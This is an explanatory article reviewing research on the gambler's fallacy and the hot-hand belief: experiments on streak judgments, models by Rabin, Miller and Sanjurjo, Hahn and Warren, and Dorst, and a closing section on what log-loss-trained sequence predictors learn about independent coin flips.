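| Heads in a row | Ten balls, refilled every two flips | Ten balls, never refilled | Six balls, refilled at random | Berkeley students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 45% | 45% |
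| 2 | 50% | 38% | 42% | 41% |
| 5 | 44% | 0% | 41% | 38% |
| 9 | 44% | Impossible | 41% | 35% |

Refilling the urn every two flips makes the bias appear and disappear, while never refilling it makes the bias grow far too quickly. Random refills come closest to the students' average estimates, although those estimates kept falling after the urn's predictions had levelled off. The first estimate fits because the urn was given six balls. The median student answered 50% throughout, so a six-ball urn may describe very few individuals.

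None of these urn models explains the effect of a pause or a new block without a further assumption, the simplest being that people treat a break as a refill. Grouping would then determine when the urn is refilled, and the law of small numbers would determine what people expect until the next refill. Roney and Trick themselves proposed that the two work together this way. Grouping alone does not predict whether people will expect a reversal or a continuation, or how their expectations should change as a streak grows. After reviewing rival explanations of how people judge sequences, Rao and Hastie also favoured Rabin's version of the law of small numbers.

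People who believe in the law of small numbers should also misjudge the past. *The retrospective gambler's fallacy* (Oppenheimer and Monin, 2009) reports three studies in which people thought that an event that seemed rare came from a longer sequence than one that seemed common. Someone who walks into a room and sees a coin land heads five times in a row may conclude that the flipping has been going on for a long time. But those five flips had the same 1 in 32 chance of all being heads whether they were the first five or came after a thousand others. The belief that short samples should look balanced explains this mistake, because it makes an unbalanced sample seem to need many attempts. The mistake is about past flips, so a belief that future flips will correct a streak does not explain it.

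The urn only approximates what people believe, because it is a single theory of the coin, and Benjamin and colleagues found that no such theory fit the same people's answers about both streaks and totals. None of these accounts gives a special role to failed guesses, which Mossbridge and colleagues consider necessary for the fallacy. The accounts also leave open whether people learned to expect balance from ordinary experience, where some things do run out.

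## When do people expect a streak to continue instead?

Someone who thinks tails is due after four heads may also think that a basketball player who has just scored four times is more likely to score again. The second expectation is called the hot-hand belief. It seems to contradict the gambler's fallacy, and the law of small numbers does not explain it without a further assumption.

In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky surveyed 100 fans about the hot hand. They also studied a season of shots by the Philadelphia 76ers, a set of free throws and a controlled shooting experiment. Players seemed no more likely to score after hits than after misses. They called the hot hand a cognitive illusion, according to the economist Joshua Miller's blog post *the original hot hand preprint* (2015). They argued that fans expect random sequences to alternate more than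 they do, so an ordinary streak of hits looks too long to be luck.

The basketball evidence is now mixed. Miller and Sanjurjo (2015), in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?*, proved that a standard measure of streaks is biased, and the 1985 data show signs of streak shooting after correcting for that bias. Yaari and Eisenmann also found a hot hand in more than 300,000 professional free throws. But other researchers have found no effect, or a small one in only a few players. In three-point contests, the effect may be limited to shots from the same spot. Fans who expect a streak to continue may be right about some players, though they could still overestimate the effect.

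### Expecting the wheel to turn and luck to last

The 1985 explanation doesn't account for why gamblers react to streaks differently from fans. If a streak of hits makes fans doubt that shooting is random, a streak of reds should make gamblers doubt that the roulette wheel is random. Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer showed in 2004 that the same people can treat the two kinds of streak differently within one game.

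In one experiment, 32 students in London guessed the outcomes of 200 spins of a computerised wheel that was half red and half blue. Before each spin, they chose a colour and rated their confidence in it. They won five pence for each correct guess and lost five pence for each wrong one.

Students chose a colour less often the longer the wheel had stayed on it. But they grew more confident about their next guess the more they had got right in a row, at least for streaks of up to four, and less confident after streaks of wrong guesses. Since the spins were random, a series of right and wrong guesses had the same statistical properties as a series of reds and blues.

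Ayton and Fischer suggested that people have learned to expect streaks from human performance, which can depend on confidence or tiredness, and reversals from inanimate devices. In a follow-up, *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness*, Fischer and Savranevski (2015) asked people to describe what might have produced various two-outcome series. The descriptions fell into four categories, including chance devices and human performance.

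The students may also have been learning about an unknown rate. A student who always bets on a reversal might take several correct guesses as evidence that the method works. Ayton and Fischer had told 15 of the students that the outcomes followed a system they could learn, so those students could reasonably gain confidence from success. The other 17 thought they were gambling on roulette, and their confidence rose too.

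### Success at guessing a fair coin

In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025) tested this kind of learning with coins. In five experiments with more than 12,000 people, most participants guessed the outcomes of five fair flips, and some then guessed five more. Two experiments used a real coin that participants flipped themselves, and the other three used a virtual one.

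Participants estimated how many of another 20 guesses about a fair coin they would get right. The best estimate is 10, whatever has happened so far, but each earlier correct guess raised the average estimate by between 0.7 and 1.2. That is less than it would rise for someone who had no idea of their success rate and used the rule of succession, who would add about 2.9 for each correct guess out of five, or 1.7 for each out of ten.

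Past success also raised bets slightly. In three experiments, participants chose how many of their next five guesses they had to get right to win a prize, and each earlier correct guess raised the average target by 0.10 to 0.17. In the cash versions, the prize was 25 cents for a target of zero and doubled with each step, up to $8 for a target of five. The best target was three, which paid an average of $1.00, compared with 81 cents for two and 75 cents for four.

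Unlucky participants were more pessimistic than lucky ones were optimistic, especially with the virtual coin. Some may have suspected that the virtual coin was rigged, since people with extreme results were more likely to say its outcomes were not random. Results with the real coin did not affect whether people thought it was random, but success still made them more optimistic about guessing correctly.

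When Roberts and colleagues accounted for the total number of correct guesses, the length of the latest correct streak generally had no effect. These participants seemed to be estimating their own success rate. They were not showing the hot-hand belief in its strict sense, which is that a recent streak means a person has become more likely to succeed.

The same coin can lead people to expect a reversal on the next flip but more of the same result over the next 20. In one experiment, some people only watched the coin or chose which of two coins to flip. For each additional head they saw in five flips, they expected 0.87 more heads in the next 20. But people who guessed each flip tended to predict reversals from one flip to the next.

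### Does it matter what produces the streak?

Experiments that compare coins with athletes often change both what produces the streak and whether people know the odds. People know that a coin lands heads half the time, but they usually have to guess how often an athlete succeeds. Rao and Hastie separated these two differences in six online experiments with 1,351 people.

Each participant judged either balls drawn from a bingo cage, an investment analyst's results or a company's share price. The balls were red or blue, and the analyst's portfolio and the share price rose or fell each time. Participants saw 18 sequences of eight outcomes, revealed one at a time. Six of these ended in streaks of two to seven, and the other 12 ended in a reversal.

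In two experiments, people had no information about the rate. In two others, they were told that it was equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and in another two it was fixed at 0.5. In each pair, people in one experiment estimated the probability of the next outcome, and people in the other chose an outcome. The table shows the average probability that people gave to the streak continuing.

| Rate | Source | 2 in a row | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
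|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Bingo cage | 46% | 48% | 58% | 67% | 66% | 75% |
| Unknown | Analyst | 49% | 57% | 64% | 72% | 73% | 81% |
| Unknown | Company | 48% | 61% | 69% | 79% | 79% | 84% |
| One of three | Bingo cage | 45% | 57% | 67% | 71% | 74% | 76% |
| One of three | Analyst | 51% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 86% |
| One of three | Company | 52% | 54% | 62% | 72% | 74% | 77% |
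| Fixed at 0.5 | Bingo cage | 43% | 44% | 46% | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Analyst | 48% | 52% | 53% | 57% | 58% | 64% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Company | 45% | 49% | 60% | 60% | 62% | 70% |

When the rate was unknown, the longer a streak was, the more people expected it to continue, even for the bingo cage. This was sensible, because after seven identical outcomes out of eight, the rule of succession gives an 80% probability that the next will be the same, close to people's average estimates of 75% to 84%.

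When there were three possible rates, the correct probability after seven in a row was about 72%, and it could not exceed 75%. The average estimates for the cage and the company were only slightly too high, but the average for the analyst reached 86%. Rao and Hastie doubted that this was because people expect extra persistence from a person with a goal, since people who chose an outcome were no more likely to predict a continuation for the analyst.

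The clearest gambler's fallacy appeared when people knew that the cage held 50 red and 50 blue balls. Before starting, they had to answer questions correctly, and the researchers checked that they understood each ball went back before the next draw. On average, they still put the probability that a streak would continue at only 43% to 46%. Unlike the Berkeley students' estimates, this average did not fall steadily as streaks grew.

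Even when the instructions said that values rose exactly half the time, people came to expect long streaks to continue for the analyst and the company. This was not clearly a mistake, because an analyst, unlike a bingo cage with fixed contents, could have good and bad spells that average out to that rate.

The next table shows the share of people who predicted a continuation when they had to choose an outcome.

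| Rate | Source | 2 in a row | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Bingo cage | 34% | 44% | 50% | 59% | 64% | 63% |
| Unknown | Analyst | 33% | 53% | 60% | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Unknown | Company | 32% | 55% | 66% | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| One of three | Bingo cage | 34% | 52% | 55% | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| One of three | Analyst | 27% | 42% | 53% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| One of three | Company | 28% | 52% | 54% | 63% | 58% | 63% |
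| Fixed at 0.5 | Bingo cage | 31% | 20% | 21% | 25% | 27% | 32% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Analyst | 23% | 26% | 34% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Company | 26% | 27% | 41% | 47% | 53% | 53% |

After two identical outcomes, at least about two thirds of people predicted a reversal in every condition, even for the analyst and the company. Rao and Hastie took this as a sign that, whatever produces the outcomes, people first imagine them running out, as in Rabin's urn. But a sequence that ends in two reds can contain more blues overall, so predicting blue may be reasonable when the rate is unknown.

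With the fixed cage, 30% of those who chose outcomes and 18% of those who gave probabilities explained their choices by saying they expected outcomes to balance, compared with 6% and 4% with three possible cages. These figures are rough, because two people who categorized the explanations agreed on only 58% of them.

The sequences contained more long streaks than a fair device would normally produce. Everyone saw one sequence end in six identical outcomes and another end in seven, but 18 sequences from a fair device would include fewer than one such ending on average. This may have made some people doubt the stated rate and expect streaks to continue, but it cannot explain why they expected reversals from the fixed cage.

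Knowing the rate seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine produces the streak. The analyst is an imperfect stand-in for an athlete, though, because a portfolio also depends on the market. Earlier work that Rao and Hastie describe suggests that having a goal is not enough for people to expect a streak. People expected streaks from a competitive car salesman but not from a little sister shooting baskets, although both were trying to improve.

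### How expecting reversals can lead to expecting streaks

Rabin's urn already showed how a believer in the law of small numbers can read too much into a short streak. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler’s and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, extended the idea to rates that may change over time. In their main example, an investor follows a fund whose yearly return is the average ability of its managers plus luck. Suppose that all managers are in fact equally able and that luck is independent from year to year. The investor instead believes that luck tends to reverse:

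luck this year = new chance − αρ × [luck last year + δρ × luck two years ago + (δρ)² × luck three years ago + …]

Here α is the strength of the gambler's fallacy, δ is how persistent the influence of past luck is, and ρ is the share of managers who stay from one year to the next. Turnover matters because the investor expects reversals only within each manager's own record, and so does not expect a new manager to have a bad year just because the previous one had a good year.

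The investor learns correctly from the returns but never questions the belief in reversals. Because of that belief, the investor expects fewer streaks than actually occur, and explains the extra ones by deciding that some managers are better than others. The investor then takes a streak of good returns as a sign that better managers have joined the fund.

The investor also overestimates how often managers leave. Someone who thought every manager left after a year would predict returns correctly, because no manager would have a record long enough for luck to reverse. But an investor who knows that managers stay longer can't believe this. Rabin and Vayanos proved that such an investor, if only slightly biased, expects a reversal after one good year and a continuation after a long enough streak. Their calculations showed the same pattern for stronger biases.

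The table gives an example with α = 0.2, δ = 0.7 and an investor who believes that 60% of managers stay each year. The fund beats its long-run average by 10 percentage points in every year of the streak. The table shows the effects on the investor's forecast for the next year, in percentage points, calculated from an approximation for weak biases.

| Good years in a row | Effect of expecting luck to reverse | Effect of thinking managers are better | Forecast compared with average |
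|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | +1.03 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −1.70 | +1.64 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −2.00 | +2.23 | +0.23 |
| 6 | −2.06 | +2.45 | +0.39 |

The correct forecast is always the average return. The investor starts to expect an above-average return after the third good year, because the belief that managers have improved fades more slowly than the expectation that luck will reverse. The errors are small because the two mistaken beliefs nearly cancel.

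If people know that a coin is fair, they cannot explain a streak by a change in its rate, so only the expectation of a reversal remains. Bradley (2024), in *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, uses a version of the theory for coins:

P(heads next) = θ − α × [(s₁ − θ) + δ(s₂ − θ) + δ²(s₃ − θ) + …]

Here θ is the rate of heads, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the latest flip and the two before it, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. For a fair coin and the same α and δ, the formula gives the probability of another head as 40% after one head, 33% after two and 28% after three. Rabin and Vayanos based α and δ on the sequences from Rapoport and Budescu. These values imply a stronger bias than the Berkeley students showed.

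The theory fits Rao and Hastie's experiments with a rate of 0.5, in which people switched from expecting a reversal to expecting a continuation for the analyst and the company, but not for the cage. It also fits the behaviour of the Danish lottery players, who avoided numbers after one win but favoured them after several, and of Anderson's students, who came to expect repeats as the trials went on.

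But ordinary learning about an unknown rate would also make people expect long streaks to continue. The theory differs in claiming that people learn too much from streaks because they expected reversals. Rao and Hastie's most direct check of this claim used three possible rates, and they found a clear excess only in the probabilities for the analyst. The evidence that the gambler's fallacy causes the hot-hand belief is therefore still limited.

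Bradley's own experiment is harder to explain. He told 201 people online that a coin was fair and its flips were independent, then showed them 14 flips at a time. When they bet on the next flip, they tended to expect a reversal. When they estimated how often the next flip would be heads, the same people tended to expect a continuation. Showing the flips as letters or as a graph made no significant difference.

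Perhaps people doubted that the coin was fair. After many heads, they might think that the coin favours heads but that the next flip is still due to be tails. They may bet on what they expect from the next flip but base their estimates on what they think of the coin. This could also explain why people in the experiments by Roberts and colleagues predicted reversals from flip to flip but expected more heads in the next 20 flips.

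It does not explain why the Berkeley students expected reversals when they answered similar questions about frequencies. The two studies showed people different sequences, and Bradley's participants had little reason to answer carefully, because an error of ten percentage points cost them only about a third of a cent.

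## Could ordinary experience of chance teach people to expect reversals?

Anyone who has watched many coin flips could have noticed that tails follows heads only half the time. Nickerson asked in his 2002 review why experience does not correct the gambler's fallacy, and Miller and Sanjurjo took up his question. The fallacy seems to become more common as people grow up. *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (Dorst 2024) cites studies in which infants expected repeats, while the expectation of reversals appeared in elementary school and peaked among college students. That expectation also became less common when people had to answer quickly or were distracted, so it does not seem to be a careless first reaction.

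Some researchers suspect that people learn to expect reversals from watching chance events. Short sequences of fair coin flips have properties that could mislead an attentive observer.

### Some patterns take longer to appear

Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, start from the premise that people see a limited number of coin flips and can keep only the last few in mind, so their experience is like a small window sliding along a fairly short sequence. Under these conditions, some patterns are less likely than others to appear at all.

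In three flips of a fair coin, HH appears in three of the eight possible sequences (HHH, HHT and THH), and HT appears in four (HHT, HTH, HTT and THT). Yet both patterns appear equally often on average, because HHH contains HH twice. HH can overlap itself, so its appearances cluster in fewer sequences.

The same clustering makes HH slower to arrive. Someone flipping a coin until HT appears waits an average of two flips for the first head and another two for the next tail, or four in all. Someone waiting for HH also needs two flips on average to get the first head. The next flip then either completes the pattern or sends them back to the start, with equal probability. If W is the average wait, then

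W = 2 + 1 + W/2

which gives W = 6. The differences are larger for longer patterns.

| Pattern | Average wait | Length of sequence | Chance of appearing at least once | Average number of appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6 flips | 3 flips | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| HT | 4 flips | 3 flips | 50% | 0.5 |
| HHHH | 30 flips | 20 flips | 48% | 1.06 |
| HHHT | 16 flips | 20 flips | 75% | 1.06 |

A bet that HHHT will appear somewhere in the next 20 flips is therefore much more likely to win than the same bet on HHHH. This is true even though it sounds a lot like the gambler's fallacy.

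After three heads, the next flip is still equally likely to complete HHHH or HHHT. The wait for HHHH is longer on average because someone waiting for it has to start again after a tail, while someone waiting for HHHT who sees a fourth head still needs only a tail. A gambler who bets on tails after seeing three heads is therefore making a different bet from one who picks HHHT before the flipping starts.

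Hahn and Warren do not dispute this. They claim that the fallacy is a smaller error than it seems because it is so close to a true belief. Sun, Tweney and Wang criticised their treatment of the fallacy in 2010, and Hahn and Warren defended it the same year in a reply, *Why three heads are a better bet than four*.

The argument works only if people remember whether they have seen a pattern but not how often. Anyone who kept count would find HHHH and HHHT equally common. Dorst objects that Hahn and Warren do not explain why people would ignore the count.

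The waiting-time explanation also makes a wrong prediction about alternating patterns. HTHT can overlap itself and takes an average of 20 flips to appear, compared with 18 for HTHH. Someone who had learned from such differences should lean towards heads after HTH. But people whom Kleinberg and colleagues asked to imitate coin flips wrote tails after HTH 56% of the time.

The account does suggest why people might confuse a coin with a deck of cards. *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, by Farmer, Warren and Hahn, argues that limited experience makes it almost impossible to tell whether someone is putting balls back into an urn after each draw. Suppose an urn starts with ten red and ten blue balls, and someone draws 20 times. The chance of seeing four reds in a row at least once is 48% if each ball goes back and 46% if it does not. The chance of seeing three reds followed by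 a blue at least once is 75% if each ball goes back and 82% if it does not.

Counting what follows three reds would show a clearer difference between the two urns. Over many such sets of 20 draws, the next ball is red 50% of the time if each ball is put back after it is drawn, and only 41% of the time if it is not. The urns are hard to tell apart mainly for someone who notes only which patterns have turned up.

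### The share of heads that follow heads

Even people who keep count can get the wrong answer. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, imagine someone who flips a fair coin a fixed number of times, records each flip that comes straight after a head, and then works out what share of the recorded flips were heads. The expected share is below one half.

Three flips are enough to show it.

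| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them contain a flip that follows a head. The average share of heads among such flips in these six sequences is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1)/6, or 5/12, which is about 42%. But across the whole table, four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads, which is exactly half.

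The average share is too low because it gives every sequence the same weight, not because the coin tends to reverse. Sequences with many flips to write down have heads bunched together, so they also tend to have a high share of heads. HHH, for example, contributes two flips but counts no more than HTT, which contributes one.

Miller and Sanjurjo proved that this happens for any rate between 0 and 1 and any sequence of at least three flips. It also happens after longer streaks, provided the sequence is at least two flips longer than the streak. The bias usually shrinks as sequences get longer and grows as streaks get longer. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads is 49.5% after one head but only 35% after five heads in a row. This bias led Miller and Sanjurjo to reopen the debate about basketball.

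A forecaster could look skilled by averaging success rates across short sequences. Suppose the forecaster watches many separate sets of three coin flips and predicts tails after every head. Half of all the predictions will be right, but the average success rate per set will be 7/12, or 58%. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a similar trick with share prices, in which the forecaster chooses when to predict and always predicts that a streak will end.

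Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *How Experience Confirms the Gambler's Fallacy when Sample Size is Neglected*, suggest that people could fool themselves in the same way. In their model, a person sees many short sequences, notes how often a success follows a success in each, and updates a belief about that rate. Their earlier working paper gives each sequence a weight of M^α, where M is the number of relevant flips and α measures how much attention the person pays to that number.

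A person with an α of 0 ignores the number of flips and weighs all the shares equally. After enough sets of three flips, this person will be sure that heads follows heads 42% of the time. With an α of 0.5, the belief settles at about 46%. Only a person with an α of 1, who gives full weight to the number of flips, ends up at 50%. More experience makes people with a lower α more certain of a wrong answer. This is the kind of explanation Nickerson had found missing.

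The model builds on evidence that people often neglect sample size. It also predicts a stronger bias after longer streaks, and the Berkeley students showed this pattern. For sequences of ten flips, the expected share of heads after a single head is 44.5%, close to the students' average estimate of 45%. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody knows the length of the sequences the students had learned from.

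The selection effect does not make the participants' answers correct, because Benjamin and colleagues asked for a percentage across all the sets that began with a given streak, and pooling the sets removes the bias.

The model also requires people to track heads and tails separately. If someone notes how often the coin switches after either outcome, the average share of switches is exactly one half, however many flips they watch. When they combine heads and tails this way, the bias remains only after streaks of two or more. Tracking outcomes separately seems natural for hits and misses or wet and dry days, but less so for a coin.

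Sun and Wang argued in 2015 that the selection effect has limited implications for human judgement, and that waiting times in an endless sequence matter more. Dorst objects that they, like Hahn and Warren, take the neglect of numbers for granted.

### Doubting that the outcomes are independent

Steven Pinker's simpler answer, from 1997, is that many everyday processes do reverse, as when cards run out or runners tire. But many others build on themselves, as reputations and moods can, so Dorst asks why people would generalise only from the processes that reverse.

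His answer concerns a person who does not know which kind of process they are watching. The person is a Bayesian, someone who starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis accounts for what happens. Dorst considers three hypotheses, all of which give each outcome half the time in the long run:

- Switchy: the longer a streak, the more likely it is to end.
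- Steady: every outcome has a probability of 0.5, whatever came before.
- Sticky: the longer a streak, the more likely it is to continue.

In his main version, the person gives each hypothesis a probability of one third at the start. The probability that a streak will continue is then an average over the three:

P(streak continues) = 0.5 − c × [P(Switchy) − P(Sticky)]

The term c is how far the probability that a streak continues departs from 0.5 under Switchy and Sticky. It is 0.08 after one outcome and rises by 0.08 with each further outcome in the streak, up to 0.40. For example, someone who gives Switchy 40%, Steady 40% and Sticky 20% puts the probability that a streak of three will continue at about 45%. Anyone who thinks Switchy is more likely than Sticky will expect a reversal.

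Dorst shows that fair flips usually do not count equally against Switchy and Sticky, even though the two are mirror images in the setup. The table shows how each completed streak changes the odds of Switchy against Sticky, calculated from his probabilities.

| Length of streak | Chance of a switch if Switchy | Chance of a switch if Sticky | Share of streaks in fair flips | Odds of Switchy against Sticky multiply by |
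|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 50% | 1.38 |
| 2 | 66% | 34% | 25% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 74% | 26% | 12.5% | 1.06 |
| 4 | 82% | 18% | 6.3% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 3.1% | 0.26 |
| 6 | 90% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.03 |

A streak of two, for instance, contains one continuation, which favours Sticky, and then a switch, which favours Switchy more strongly because it comes later. Seven in eight streaks are three or shorter, and all of these favour Switchy. Long streaks favour Sticky so heavily that, on a logarithmic scale, they exactly balance the short ones. But many observers see few long streaks, so most lean towards Switchy while they are still learning that the process is Steady.

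This result depends on how the hypotheses are defined. If Switchy meant a 70% chance of a switch after every outcome, and Sticky a 30% chance, fair flips would, on average, count equally against both. Dorst found that his result held under several changes, such as uncertainty about the long-run rate or about how strongly the process departs from 0.5. But in the versions he describes, the chance of a switch still depends on more than the last outcome.

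The effect is also small for someone with a good memory. In an online summary with the same title as his paper, Dorst reports that after 50 fair flips the average probabilities are 83% for Steady, 14% for Switchy and 3% for Sticky, and the average probability of a switch is 51.4%. After 150 flips, Steady reaches about 95%, and the person thinks a streak of three has about a 49% chance of continuing.

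Dorst argues that the doubt persists because memory is limited. Someone who sees 1,000 flips but remembers only how many heads came up in each block of 50 would, on average, give a streak a 47.2% chance of continuing after two identical results and a 45.8% chance after three. The Berkeley students gave it a 41% chance after only two.

The model succeeds most clearly in explaining why people can expect a reversal after a short streak and a continuation after a long one. A long enough streak is strong evidence for Sticky. In one simulation with a poorer memory, the average probability of a continuation is 44.5% after three identical outcomes in a row but 57.1% after eight. Many people switch this way when judging an analyst or a company, but the Berkeley students did not when judging coins.

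The argument does not apply to a coin that a person knows to be fair and independent. Steady then has probability 1, Switchy and Sticky have probability 0, and the formula gives 0.5 after any streak. Dorst accepts this, but replies that anyone who expects a reversal either does not know that the flips are independent or is not using that knowledge. He adds that few people should be certain of independence, and points out that a coin tossed and caught in the hand lands about 51% of the time on the side that started face up.

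That bias is a poor reason to expect reversals. It makes a repeat slightly more likely if the person flips the coin again from the side it landed on, and a reversal more likely only if they turn the coin over first. Computer-simulated flips, like those the Berkeley students judged, have no starting side. Rao and Hastie's participants also expected reversals from a bingo cage, after showing that they understood each ball was returned to the cage once drawn.

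A LessWrong commenter on *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* objected that Dorst's Bayesians commit no fallacy. If someone picked one of the three processes at random, with equal chances, these predictions would be the best possible. They would lose a little accuracy when the process was Steady but gain more when it was not. Dorst deliberately uses "gambler's fallacy" for any expectation of reversals when the outcomes are in fact independent. If the fallacy requires people to know that the outcomes are independent, his Bayesians show only negative recency.

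The model must also explain why people expect reversals more strongly when they predict an outcome than when they give a probability. Dorst suggests that people make a prediction by imagining several possible outcomes and picking the more common one. Someone who puts the chance of a continuation at 45% and imagines 20 outcomes would predict a continuation only about a third of the time.

Dorst later helped test this idea in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy* (Xiang, Dorst and Gershman, 2025), a study that asked 750 people about truly independent sequences. People's choices showed the gambler's fallacy, but the researchers did not find it in the probabilities people gave. Imagined samples from those probabilities could not reproduce the choices. The researchers concluded that the fallacy arises when people decide, not when they judge probabilities, which counts against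 Dorst's model and most others.

*A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* disputes the finding. It reanalyzes the same data and reports that the fallacy does appear in probability judgments. The Berkeley estimates also suggest that it does.

### Watching 200 flips in pieces

Farmer and colleagues tested more directly whether watching random events changes people's ideas about chance. They asked 118 people at the University of Manchester to invent 200 coin flips and to rate how likely a fair coin was to have produced each of ten sequences. The participants then watched 200 random flips, one every 0.7 seconds, and did both tasks again.

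Everyone saw the same 200 flips, but one group saw them in two chunks of 100, another in 20 chunks of 10, and the third in 40 chunks of 5. Between chunks, participants pressed a key to continue, which usually took about a second.

Before watching, people alternated about 60% of the time in their own sequences and gave the highest ratings to sequences that alternated at about the same rate. Afterwards, the group with chunks of 100 alternated about 50% of the time. The group with chunks of ten also alternated significantly less than before, but the group with chunks of five hardly changed. The ratings followed the same pattern.

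The streaks participants invented also changed. At first, participants ended a streak of three about twice as often as they extended it to four. In the group with chunks of 100, the ratio of extended to ended streaks rose from 0.42 to 0.77, still below the 1 expected from a fair coin. In the group with chunks of five, it rose only from 0.40 to 0.45.

Farmer and colleagues see the results as support for Hahn and Warren's account. They had predicted that longer chunks would have a larger effect, partly because breaks limit how many times HHHH can appear. It could appear at most 194 times with chunks of 100, 140 with chunks of ten and 80 with chunks of five. The researchers suggest that chunks of five had little effect because they resemble the short sequences of chance events that people encounter in daily life.

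But breaks remove just as many opportunities to see HHHT. Hahn and Warren's argument depends on whether a pattern appears at all, and that measure gives a different prediction. The table compares this measure with the share of heads among flips that follow heads, which matters in Miller and Sanjurjo's model.

| Length of chunk | Chance that HHHH appears in a chunk | Chance that HHHT appears in a chunk | Expected share of heads after a head |
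|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 41.4% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 97.3% | Over 99.9% | 49.5% |

If people had noted only whether each pattern appeared, they should have learned the strongest bias from chunks of ten, where the gap between HHHH and HHHT is widest, but their bias shrank. The last column fits the results better. People who began by repeating an outcome about 40% of the time would have seen nothing surprising in chunks of five and more repeats than they expected in longer chunks. The fit is only partial, because the bias after longer streaks does not shrink steadily as chunks get longer.

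Hahn and Warren's account does better at predicting which patterns people write. Farmer and colleagues counted how often each of the 16 possible patterns of four flips appeared in the sequences participants invented. These counts correlated with each pattern's chance of appearing in 20 random flips, at 0.82 before participants watched the coin and 0.92 afterwards. They correlated less strongly with a measure of each pattern's irregularity, at 0.52 before and 0.67 afterwards.

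A more ordinary explanation for the effect of the breaks is that they hide streaks. Someone watching chunks of five sees at most five identical outcomes in a row before a break. If people treat each chunk as a fresh start, as Roney and Trick's experiments suggest, they may not notice a streak that runs across a break. The researchers had also told participants that they would see a genuine random sequence and then have to produce one, so some may have imitated what they saw.

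When asked about their beliefs at the end, 80% of the participants said they would bet on tails after five heads in a row, but three quarters of these people also said that heads and tails were equally likely. Only 27 of the 118 said that tails was more likely. Even so, 87% called it counterintuitive that a run of heads does not make tails more likely.

The 27 people who believed tails was more likely had not alternated significantly more than the others in the sequences they invented at the start. An alternation rate above 50% is therefore a poor sign that someone believes in the gambler's fallacy, and a fall in that rate does not show that a belief has changed. Farmer and colleagues asked about beliefs only after everyone had watched the 200 flips, so the experiment cannot show how many people had thought tails was due beforehand.

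## What should a system trained to predict sequences learn about independent outcomes?

Participants in Farmer and colleagues' study watched 200 coin flips, but a sequence predictor can train on billions. The small network in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) trained on 12.8 million sequences of 511 flips each. Whether so much data removes the gambler's fallacy depends on which sequences it contains and what the training rewards.

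### The cost of a wrong probability

Developers usually train sequence predictors to minimise log loss, also called cross-entropy. If a predictor gave probability q to the outcome that then happened, its loss is −log₂ q bits. The loss is 2 bits when q is 1/4, 1 bit when q is 1/2, and 0 when q is 1.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and a predictor gives heads a probability of q. Its average loss per flip is

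−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q)

The slope of this average with respect to q is proportional to (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The loss therefore falls as q rises towards p and increases once q passes p, so it is lowest when q equals p.

For a fair coin, the lowest possible average loss is 1 bit per flip. A predictor that assigns a 0.4 chance to another head after every head, and to another tail after every tail, averages 1.029 bits. Over 1,000 flips, the extra 0.029 bits per flip adds up to about 29 bits. A predictor that always answers 0.5 then typically assigns the whole sequence hundreds of millions of times the probability that the first predictor does. After about 400 flips, the expected difference in loss between the two is twice its standard deviation.

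People who only guess the next flip get no such correction. Training with log loss also avoids the mistake in Miller and Sanjurjo's model of experience, in which a person weights every short sequence equally. Training adds up the loss over all the flips, so a sequence with many flips after heads counts for more than a sequence with only one such flip.

The correction is weakest after long streaks, because they are rare. The Berkeley students gave another head a 35% chance after nine in a row. The same error would raise a predictor's expected loss on the next flip by 0.068 bits, but with a fair coin, only one flip in 256 follows a streak of nine or more. Averaged over all flips, the increase is less than 0.0003 bits, so an error limited to long streaks could persist much longer in training than an error made after every flip.

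### Coins with an unknown rate

A predictor trained only on fair coins should learn to give heads a probability of 0.5, whatever the earlier flips were. If each training sequence comes from a coin with a different rate of heads, the earlier flips help predict the next one. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) sets out the general result that average log loss is lowest for the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the possible sources and weights each by how common it is in training and how well it explains the sequence so far. This does not guarantee that any particular network will learn to make that prediction.

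For coins, a common family of such predictions after k heads in n flips is

(k + a) / (n + 2a)

The predictor behaves as if it had already seen *a* extra heads and *a* extra tails. As *Context parroting* (2025) notes, *a* = 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession, and *a* = 0.5 corresponds to the Jeffreys prior, which treats very lopsided coins as more common. Information theorists call the *a* = 0.5 version the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. Larger values of *a* suit a world in which most coins are nearly fair.

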